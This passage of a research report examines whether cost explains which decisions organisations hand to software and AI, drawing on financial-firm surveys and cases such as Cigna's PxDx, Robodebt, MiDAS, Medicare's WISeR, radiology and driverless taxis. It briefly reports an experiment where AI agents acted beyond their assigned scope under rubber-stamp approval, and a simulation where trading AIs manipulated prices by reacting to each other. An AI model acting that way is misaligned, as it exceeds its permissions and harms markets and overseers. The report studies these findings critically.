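| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% | 48 |
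| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The 2% understates how many firms have given agents decision authority. An agent that may refund any fee under £50 belongs in the second row because it acts within set rules, but its refunds take effect unless someone intervenes. The letting agency's automatic refusals would also belong there. If such cases count, up to 46% of the firms may have let an agent decide something. The survey doesn't show how much those decisions matter, and some of the actions may be as minor as filing a document.

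Firms were much more reluctant to use agents where mistakes are serious. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% used them, or planned to within a year, for any sensitive activity such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers, compared with 34% for automated messages to customers. This fits the broad version of the claim, since a bad payment usually costs a bank more than a clumsy email. Legal permission could also explain it, because regulators watch payments and customer outcomes more closely. Capability seems a less likely explanation for payments, because a program can easily make a payment once someone has decided on it, though deciding when to pay may still be hard.

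The results come from a small group of firms reporting on themselves to the authorities that supervise them, so some may have preferred to describe cautious arrangements. The 2% represents two firms, and one more would raise it by a percentage point. While 94% reported company-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. A policy that requires human approval doesn't guarantee careful review, particularly where nobody monitors how people apply it.

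Survey answers can vary widely with the wording of the question. CIO Dive cites a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. If acting within set rules counts as autonomy, the British figure is at least 58% of firms with agents. The remaining gap could come from which firms were surveyed or from a looser definition of autonomy.

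The 2% also can't be compared with the 2% in the previous survey to see whether autonomy has grown. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of AI use cases at 118 firms. A use case is one application of AI, such as fraud detection, and large international banks had a median of 49 each. The 2026 figure counts firms and covers only agents. If 100 firms had ten use cases each and 20 of the firms ran one fully autonomous system, those systems would make up 2% of use cases, but 20% of the firms would have one.

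The 2024 survey shows that automated decisions in finance don't depend on agents. Firms said that 55% of their use cases involved some automated decision-making, while foundation models, the general models behind today's agents, made up only 17% of use cases. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, an older technique that combines many simple decision rules to make a prediction. A survey of agents alone would miss a bank's long-established scoring system, even if that system decided more cases than all of the bank's agents.

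### Reliance on outside suppliers

Financial firms increasingly buy AI rather than build it. Outside suppliers provided 17% of use cases in the 2022 survey and 33% in 2024. DIGIT puts the 2026 share at 39% of AI systems. Among the systems that firms consider highly material, it puts the share at 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. Materiality covers a system's effect on the firm's business and finances as well as the number of customers involved. The regulators warn that changes in the respondents and the questions limit comparisons between surveys.

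The computer-vision studies suggested that suppliers could bring automation to firms that could not afford to build their own systems. The Bank of England expected firms to rely more on third-party suppliers as models became more complex and outsourcing became cheaper. In 2024, suppliers provided 65% of the use cases in human resources and 64% in risk and compliance.

Firms that buy AI systems still bear the cost of checking them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, while 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. In 2024, 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, which the Bank of England attributed largely to third-party models.

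These figures suggest that firms buy many important systems they can't inspect well, which fits poorly with Hydari and Muzaffar's prediction that firms will buy AI whose output they can easily verify and keep closer control of the rest. The prediction could still hold if firms check each result carefully and keep the final sign-off, but a question about understanding the system wouldn't show whether they do.

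Firms also rely heavily on a few suppliers. The three largest accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. In the 2024 survey, the top three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers (up from 18% in 2022) and 33% of the data providers. A bank that keeps every decision with its own staff may therefore still depend on the same few companies as its competitors, and a faulty update could affect many banks at once.

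### The reasons firms give for holding back

Official adoption figures show more clearly which firms use AI than why others don't. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 16% of British firms had adopted AI, and large firms were more than twice as likely to have done so as small ones. Appel and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau's business survey found 9.7% of firms using AI in August 2025, up from 3.7% two years earlier. One in four information companies used it, about ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants.

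A fixed cost of integration could explain the gap in AI use between large and small firms. Capability would explain the gap between industries at least as well as cost, because language models can do much more of an information company's work than a hotel's. Neither gap shows how much authority firms give AI over decisions, since a firm that uses AI once to draft an advertisement counts as a user.

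The Bank of England and the FCA asked firms about constraints on their use of AI. In 2024, firms ranked data protection and privacy as the biggest regulatory constraint, followed by rules on resilience, cybersecurity and third parties, and then the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule about how firms treat retail customers. The biggest non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of models, followed by a shortage of skilled staff. In 2026, 40% of firms named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on third-party AI, and 34% named limited transparency.

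The price of running a model isn't among these leading answers, which is further evidence against the narrow version. The answers support several of the other explanations. Data protection concerns legal permission, although compliance also costs money. A shortage of skilled staff raises integration costs, and limited transparency makes verification harder. Robustness could relate to either capability or the consequences of errors.

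A firm's survey answer usually doesn't show whether it is weighing costs or refusing outright. If a bank says that security concerns stop it from letting agents make payments, it may have estimated that the likely losses exceed the savings, or its directors may refuse to allow it at any price. Researchers could ask whether the bank would change its mind if a supplier agreed to cover the losses. Better still, they could observe what banks do when a supplier makes that offer.

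### What individuals say they would delegate

Consumers are easier to question about their motives than companies are, because the person who answers also makes the choice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had already used AI. The researchers wrote five scenarios for each of nine areas of life and showed each person one from every area. Respondents rated how much of the task they wanted AI to do, how much they trusted it and what they expected to save or spend.

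People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical health, mental health or professional tasks. They wanted more automation where they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the same task or expected to save money, and less where they thought it would make an activity less fulfilling. Privacy worries varied widely between areas but were not linked to willingness once the other factors were accounted for.

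Expected savings therefore mattered, but so did several things a price comparison would miss. Someone who enjoys planning a family holiday may refuse a free agent that plans holidays perfectly. Economists could call the lost enjoyment a cost, but that would make the broad version of the cost claim true by definition unless they measured the enjoyment first. People who wanted AI to take the lead in a task also wanted more automation of it, but the two answers may express the same preference.

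In their own words, respondents often described AI doing much of the work while a person oversaw it or kept the final say. The situations were imagined, so respondents faced no bill or deadline. They were also consumers, who usually bear the consequences of their own decisions, unlike a bank that refuses an applicant a loan.

Programmers describe similar limits in their daily work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give AI agents. Participants were comfortable with low-risk actions of limited scope but much warier about sensitive data, destructive commands and anything outside the assigned task. How closely they supervised an agent also depended on trust and how much time they had. Time matters for the cost claim because a programmer in a hurry may approve an action without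 believing it is safe.

People's reports about their own work with AI can also be wrong. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others in which early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers thought they had worked faster. In Anthropic's June 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 86% said that AI had made them faster, but only 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought. If some of the 86% were mistaken, people may be delegating because of savings that don't exist. Their beliefs about cost would then influence what they delegate, and a researcher who measured only the true costs would fail to predict it.

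Reports of human approval need similar caution. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions by either approving each action, having a model review the actions or writing rules in advance. The agents sometimes took actions that went beyond what they were supposed to do, and a person had explicitly approved most of these. A company survey that asked only whether a human approves the agent's actions would have recorded the approved ones as human decisions.

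## Cases where a cheap, weak system was given the decision

Insurers and governments gave simple software control over important decisions years before AI agents existed. Court records, official inquiries and news investigations show how some of these systems worked and how closely people checked them. If cost determines which decisions AI controls first, weak systems should have gained authority where there were many cases and mistakes cost the deployer little.

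### Cigna's PxDx: denials in 1.2 seconds

Cigna, a large US health insurer, decides whether to pay for tests and treatments that patients have already received. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that a nurse typically screened a claim before a company doctor reviewed it, and that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Many routine tests cost no more than that, so Cigna often paid for them without reviewing the claims.

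PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", made it cheap to refuse such claims. Cigna listed the diagnoses that justify each procedure, and the software compares the codes on each claim with the list. It pays matching claims automatically and sends the others to a doctor for denial. Cigna describes this as simple sorting technology that involves no AI, and denied in its answer to a lawsuit that PxDx is even an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). If the software is that simple, its capability is less likely to explain why it was given this authority.

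The doctors seem to have reviewed the claims in name only. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, all the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One former Cigna doctor said of the process, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records.

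Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It argues that its doctors consider the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before approving a denial, and that the policies already reflect the medical evidence. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports Cigna's statement that doctors receive no more than 50 claims at a time. Cigna also says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it covers.

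Nobody has published an error rate for PxDx. A mismatch may mean that the test was unnecessary, that the doctor's office entered the wrong code, or that the list left out a good reason for the test. ProPublica reports that Cigna refused to cover one patient's $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Few such mistakes would come to light, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

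When Cigna wrongly denies a claim, the patient or the doctor loses the money. Cigna says that doctors in its network shouldn't bill patients for these denials, and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, rather than to Cigna. If the savings do go to clients, Cigna benefits less directly from denying claims, but it can still attract clients by keeping their costs down.

### What the break-even rule gives for one Cigna test

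In 2014, Cigna considered using PxDx to decide claims for a nerve damage test, which it had been paying for without review. According to ProPublica, an internal presentation estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test to the system.

To apply the break-even rule to these figures, suppose that a full review and the handling of an appeal each cost $300, and that everyone who appeals wins. Suppose also that full review would confirm every denial, which favours the human process. The calculation excludes the software's cost because Cigna was already using it.

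| How Cigna handles the claims | Reviews and appeals | Medical bills avoided | Net saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays them all without looking | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Has staff fully review each denial | $5.3 million | $2.4 million | −$2.9 million |
| Uses PxDx, and 5% of patients appeal | $0.3 million | $2.3 million | $2.0 million |

Doctors would spend about six hours a year signing PxDx denials at 1.2 seconds each. PxDx would save money until about 31% of patients appealed and won. A system could therefore make many mistakes and still be profitable if most patients didn't contest them.

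In the rule's original form, every mistake costs the deployer something, but here a wrongful denial that nobody contests saves the payer about $135. A more accurate system that denied fewer claims could therefore be worth less to the payer, even if it cost no more to run. The rule also compares a machine with a person, but nobody had been deciding whether these nerve tests were necessary until PxDx made it affordable to do so.

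Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in California in July 2023, and the cost to the company is still uncertain. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that letting an algorithm decide while a medical director "pushes the button" conflicts with that promise. The judge had to accept the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so he didn't find that the doctors had failed to review claims. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and ruled that three of the six patients couldn't challenge PxDx because the evidence showed it hadn't processed their claims.

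The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), proposed by both sides, would give them until March 2027 to argue about whether the case can cover other patients. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. Cigna will have used or defended PxDx for well over a decade before a court decides whether its doctors' review was adequate, and a legal cost that far off has little influence on a decision to automate.

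### Robodebt: averaging a year's income

Australia's Department of Human Services had to decide whether welfare recipients had under-reported their income and owed money back. When tax and welfare records disagreed, staff used to investigate by asking for payslips or contacting employers. They completed about 20,000 reviews a year. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, the department was sending about 20,000 notices a week by the end of 2016.

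The scheme relied on income averaging. Welfare payments depend on what someone earns in each fortnight, but tax records showed only annual income. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she received benefits. Her annual income would be A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging would make it look as if she had hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, even though she had reported her income correctly.

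The government began the scheme in 2015 as a budget measure and projected savings of about A$1.7 billion over five years. It expected most of this to come from recovered debts rather than lower staff costs. Recipients now had to show that they didn't owe the money, sometimes by finding payslips from years earlier. If they didn't respond, the department could raise a debt based on the average.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, found in 2023 that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice,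 requiring urgent reform*.

The Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that new legislation was needed, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The later proposal to cabinet didn't disclose that the scheme would use averaging, and the Commission found it misleading. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averages, but the government persisted until November 2019 despite heavy criticism from 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In its preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commission criticises the rushed implementation and how far officials went to help ministers find savings.

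In 2020, the Australian government agreed to a settlement over Robodebt worth A$1.2 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Robodebt therefore cost the government far more than it recovered, even before running costs.

Robodebt complicates the broad version of the cost claim. Income averaging was cheap only if officials ignored the risk that courts would make the government repay the money. A researcher who had included that risk in 2015 might have predicted that the department would keep human investigators. The case fits a claim about the costs decision-makers expected to bear, or chose to consider, better than one about the true costs.

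### MiDAS: automatic findings of fraud

Staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to investigate suspicious claims to decide whether people had lied to get benefits. In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could also issue findings of fraud by itself. The system cost about $47 million and was meant to make the agency more efficient and better at catching fraud.

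MiDAS used fixed rules to look for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) that the system could spread a worker's earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did, and so create a false discrepancy. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire and could find fraud automatically if they didn't reply within ten days. Many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency had sent it to online accounts they no longer used.

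Robert Charette, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, reported the results of the agency's later review. MiDAS had issued 40,195 findings of fraud without human involvement between October 2013 and August 2015, and 85% of them were wrong. Another 22,589 findings had involved some human work, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff may have prevented some errors, but they may also have handled different kinds of cases.

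The claimants bore most of the harm. They could owe up to four times the disputed benefits as a penalty, plus interest, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. Some filed for bankruptcy. The penalties went to the state, so it made money from a false finding unless the claimant successfully challenged it.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later refunded about $21 million. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. As with Robodebt, the legal costs came years after the government had started collecting the money.

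### Medicare's WISeR programme

A more recent programme uses newer technology and requires more human review. Traditional Medicare, the US public insurance programme used mainly by older people, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026, it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which requires approval in six states for 41 types of service that Medicare considered vulnerable to waste or fraud. Private companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, encourages them to use AI.

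CMS pays each company a share of what Medicare saves. According to the National Law Review, the saving is the number of unpaid requests multiplied by what Medicare has historically paid for that service in the region. If the average payment were $1,000 and a company's share were a hypothetical 10%, each denial that stands would earn it $100 and each approval would earn it nothing. The company isn't paid if the doctor resubmits the request and gets approval within 120 days, or if the patient wins an appeal.

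CMS also lowers a company's pay if its decisions are slow or inaccurate, but only by 5–10%, according to records described in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the records by suing CMS. In the invented example, a company with poor scores would still earn at least $90 per denial.

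Under CMS rules, a licensed clinician must review every denial, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. The AI has no authority to deny care if clinicians examine each case properly, but if they approve whatever the software recommends, WISeR works much as former employees say PxDx does. It isn't yet clear which is closer to the truth. Representative DelBene's office (2026) wrote in June that CMS hadn't released comprehensive data on the programme.

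The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in May that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). The GAO meant a transfer from the government to companies, and the companies may still leave the decisions to people.

Early results show a clear drop in treatment, but not whether it harmed patients. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients there received epidural steroid injections, a treatment for back pain, 15% less often than expected. Use of the other targeted services studied fell by nearly 20%. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026),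 in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of untargeted services didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

The researchers can't say whether patients lost care they needed. Denials may not account for the whole fall, because some doctors may have stopped requesting the treatments. EFF reports that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them denied more than it approved. A high denial rate could mean that the companies refused valid requests or that many requests didn't meet Medicare's rules.

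The evidence of delay is stronger. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals published by Senator Cantwell's office, patients were waiting two to four times as long for the affected procedures. The hospitals also had to hire staff to handle the paperwork. Neither the patients' extra pain nor the cost of the extra staff falls on CMS.

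Some of the delay came from poor integration. Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was. Hanson reports that Innovaccer's online portal missed its January opening date and an extended deadline in February. The companies needed working portals, complete letters and enough time to test their systems with doctors. The cost of running an AI model had little to do with these problems.

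The WISeR pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but Congress could end it sooner. The law that currently funds the government expires on December 11, 2026, and in June a House committee approved a spending bill that would have barred money for the pilot.

### What these cases have in common

In each case, a very large number of decisions were similar, and the deployer could leave it to the people affected to find and challenge mistakes.

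| | PxDx | Robodebt | MiDAS | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 300,000 denials in two months | Money wrongly recovered from 381,000 people | About 63,000 fraud findings in under two years | Over 20,000 denials by two companies in three months |
| Main data | Billing codes | Tax and welfare records | Claimants' and employers' reports | Doctors' requests |
| Human review | Doctors signed in batches | Not required for many debts | None for about 40,000 findings | Required for every denial |
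| What the deployer gained from an uncontested mistake | Lower medical bills for its clients or itself | A recovered "debt" | Repaid benefits and penalties | Lower Medicare spending, and a fee for the company |

The first three systems used data that organisations already held in digital form, which kept integration costs down. WISeR required new portals and paperwork, and had the most trouble getting started.

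These similarities fit the broad version of the cost claim, but they don't show that high volume caused the handovers. The public learned of PxDx, Robodebt and MiDAS because people complained about them, and we can't tell how many other high-volume decisions stayed with people.

Political motives could also explain the two government schemes. Ministers wanted budget savings and a tougher approach to welfare fraud, and might have pursued both even if human investigators had been cheaper. The first three systems also used fixed rules rather than modern AI. An AI system that could read a full medical record or a set of payslips might have avoided many of their mistakes.

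Still, the three older cases are hard for the capability view to explain. Software could compare codes and divide incomes well, but it couldn't judge whether a patient needed a test or a claimant had lied. The deployers used the results of the easier task to decide the harder question instead of waiting for software that could answer it well.

### A cheap system that worked: mortgage underwriting

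Mortgage lending shows that a simple, high-volume system can also decide well. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and guarantee investors against default. Whether they will buy a loan often determines whether a lender offers it. Human underwriters used to judge each application against written guidelines, which could take days or weeks.

In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced software that estimated the risk of mortgage default from data such as the borrower's credit history and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. These programs were statistical models with no ability outside lending, but they could answer within minutes, which saved lenders time and labour. When the software accepted an application, the lender still had to verify the information but usually didn't have to judge the risk again. The software sent doubtful applications to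 a human underwriter.

On paper, PxDx has much the same design. It approves the clear cases and refers the rest to a person. But a mortgage underwriter could examine a doubtful application and approve it, while Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials without opening the file.

Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Gail Perry and Peter Zorn compared Freddie Mac's software with human underwriters in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002). They found that the software predicted defaults more accurately and approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had underserved. Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, so the comparison wasn't fully independent.

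An experiment with car loans provides stronger evidence that machines can underwrite loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams studied 140,000 applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human or automated underwriting. The automated loans were 10.2% more profitable and defaulted 6.8% less often. Car loans are smaller and simpler than mortgages, but random assignment rules out the possibility that the machine received easier applications.

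Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had good reason to care about accuracy, because they had to cover the loss if their software approved a borrower who later defaulted. They could also check its predictions against the repayment records of millions of earlier loans. Wrongly refusing an applicant cost them less, but it still lost them a customer. Cigna, by contrast, paid nothing for a wrongful denial unless somebody challenged it.

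Mortgage decisions went to software early, but the case doesn't show whether cost or capability mattered more. There were many decisions to make and the software was cheap, but it also predicted default better than people did. The case does suggest that cheap software doesn't have to make poor decisions when the deployer bears the losses from its own mistakes.

Even this system didn't protect the companies from simultaneous losses. Both guaranteed riskier loans in the years before the financial crisis. When house prices fell, many borrowers defaulted together, and the US government took control of both companies in September 2008. The software was only part of the cause, because executives had chosen to take on more risk. But a model trained on data from years of rising prices can underestimate the risk of thousands of loans at once.

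## Cases that cost alone does not explain

Mortgage underwriting went to software that was cheap, accurate and legal to use. Cost is a weaker explanation for radiology, trading, taxis and prescription renewals, where machines began making the decisions earlier or later than their costs would suggest, or still don't make them.

### Radiology: software that mostly assists

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 radiology training places. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census found that Britain had 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed.

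By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed about 1,250 medical devices that use AI, roughly three quarters of them for radiology. Nearly all of the radiology devices assist the person reading the scan, for instance by moving scans that show a suspected stroke to the top of the queue.

Staffing figures don't show who makes the decisions. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans, so a hospital could have software read some scans and still need to hire radiologists. The few systems that regulators allow to operate autonomously are better evidence.

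If cost decides which decisions AI controls first, reporting normal chest X-rays should come first, because hospitals take so many and store them in a standard digital format. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested a commercial system on the X-rays of 1,529 patients in Denmark. The system caught 99.1% of the abnormal images, but at that sensitivity it could clear only 28% of the normal ones, or 7.8% of all the X-rays.

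A hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year would still need people to read about 92,000 of them. If a radiologist would spend a minute on each of the 8,000 or so normal images the software clears, it saves about 130 hours a year. At the average pay Mousa reports, about $250 an hour, that is worth about $32,500, which could easily be less than the cost of installing and monitoring the system. The saving is small because the software isn't accurate enough to clear more images safely, so capability is the underlying limit.

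In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), a system with good but unexceptional accuracy, to check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a specialist. In a trial that enrolled 900 patients, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) found that the system detected 87% of the people with significant disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, and the maker accepts liability for the system's errors. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so the alternative is often no examination. This case fits the broad version of the cost claim well, because the clinic bears little of the cost of errors.

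In breast screening, software has gained a smaller kind of authority, deciding how many radiologists read a mammogram. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each one. Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to that arrangement or to one in which software sent low-risk images to a single radiologist. The number of readings fell by 44%, and the clinics found at least as many cancers. A radiologist still looked at every image. American law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so even a perfect, free system couldn't replace the last reader there.

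What limits AI's control therefore differs within radiology. For chest X-rays in Europe, the limit was what the software could do at the very low miss rate that hospitals tolerate. For American mammograms, the limit is the law, so better software would make no difference until Congress or the regulator changed the rule.

### Trading: machines place the orders

Computers have placed orders on financial markets for decades. When a pension fund wants to buy a million shares, an execution program splits the purchase into small orders and spreads them over the day so the price doesn't jump. American rules require brokers to run automatic checks on these orders, such as credit limits, but don't require a person to approve each one.

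Choosing what to buy is different. 凤凰网, relaying a Financial Times report from November 2026, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. The line between human and AI decisions is blurred, because quantitative funds have long let statistical models pick trades within limits that people set. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Bridgewater had started a fund of about $2 billion that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. The restriction probably concerns AI systems that act without a person approving their strategy or positions.

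The price of running a model can't explain the restriction, since one analyst's salary would pay for a great deal of inference. Integration doesn't explain it either, because these firms already connect software to the exchanges. Verification is a better explanation. A firm can judge an execution program within a day by comparing the price it paid with the market's average price. It takes far longer to tell whether a program picks good investments or has just been lucky. A rough estimate of the number of years needed is

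T = (2 / S)²

where S is the strategy's Sharpe ratio, its average yearly return above that of a safe investment divided by the typical yearly swing in that return. The 2 is a common statistical threshold for ruling out luck. A respectable long-term strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of results. A very fast trading system that makes thousands of small, nearly independent bets a day might have a ratio of 5, and would need only about two months. On this measure, machines took over first where firms could check the results soonest.

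The worst possible loss matters too. In August 2012, the broker Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. If a firm sent 4 million orders every trading day and had one such accident in ten years, the average loss would be less than five cents per order, a minor expense under the break-even rule. But Knight needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year. A firm that could go bankrupt has good reason to pay for human approval even when it costs more than the average loss it prevents.

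Firms also have to consider how their AI systems interact with those of other firms. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs that never communicated ended up manipulating prices by responding to each other's trades. Many programs acting on similar signals could also amplify market swings. A firm can't detect either problem by testing its own system in isolation.

The cost of verifying a system and the size of the worst possible loss appear to be the main limits on AI control of trading. This supports the broad version of the cost claim only if firms count rare disasters at more than their average cost. Capability could also be the obstacle, because a firm that needs 16 years to prove a system's skill doesn't know until then whether the system is skilled.

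### Driverless taxis: authority before savings

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened a service without human drivers to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Its cars have decision authority because they brake and turn without anyone's approval. If cost determined which decisions AI controls first, Waymo should have been able to provide rides more cheaply than a human driver by then or soon afterwards.

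Fares suggest that lower cost does not explain the use of Waymo's driverless cars. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 in spring 2025, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. The gap had narrowed by the end of that year, when the averages were $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. The higher fares may show only that passengers like having a car to themselves. But Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller ventures, also lost $4.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of less than $1.7 billion.

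Remote staff are no longer the main expense. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 people were on duty at any time to answer questions from a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars. If each person cost $30 an hour, staffing would cost 70 cents per car an hour. Waymo's former rival Cruise was much less efficient. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, which suggests it was not saving labour. The remaining costs include the vehicles, their sensors, cleaning, charging and years of engineering.

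Waymo's error costs did fall below those of human drivers. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than a benchmark for human drivers. Safer driving reduces insurance costs, but when the service opened, the cars hadn't driven enough miles for anyone to know they would be safer.

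A defender of the cost view can say that investors were paying for future savings, which is probably true because a driver's wages are a large part of the cost of an ordinary taxi ride. But the cost view's prediction then depends on how many years ahead investors look and how much money they can afford to lose. A cost theory would have to choose the number of years beforehand, and choosing five years in 2020 would probably have led to the wrong prediction.

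In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The cars immediately lost their authority to operate without a human driver, although their running costs had not changed. Waymo's cars kept operating in the city. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

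Capability was the first obstacle, because no city would have accepted cars that couldn't drive safely alone. After that, the cars could operate only where they had permission, and only companies with patient investors could afford to continue. Cost seems to have affected how fast the service grew more than when the cars began driving themselves.

### Utah: the rule changed and the software did not

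In the taxi case, capability, permission and cost all changed over the same few years. Their effects are easier to separate in Utah's prescription pilot. Doctronic, an AI health company, has run a medical chatbot since 2023 and sells video visits with doctors in all 50 states for $39. In January 2026, its AI began handling requests to renew prescriptions in Utah. It had comparable software and doctors in other states, but not legal permission for the AI to handle renewals there.

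Utah granted that permission through a programme that lets companies test AI under relaxed rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, commits the state not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against the AI. It also protects doctors from discipline for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. The agreement leaves federal law and patients' right to sue unchanged. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law also technically bars AI from handling prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

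To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI checks her answers against a national prescription database and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to change a dose, start a new medicine or renew a controlled drug. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs, though later sources give 191 or about 190. Each renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

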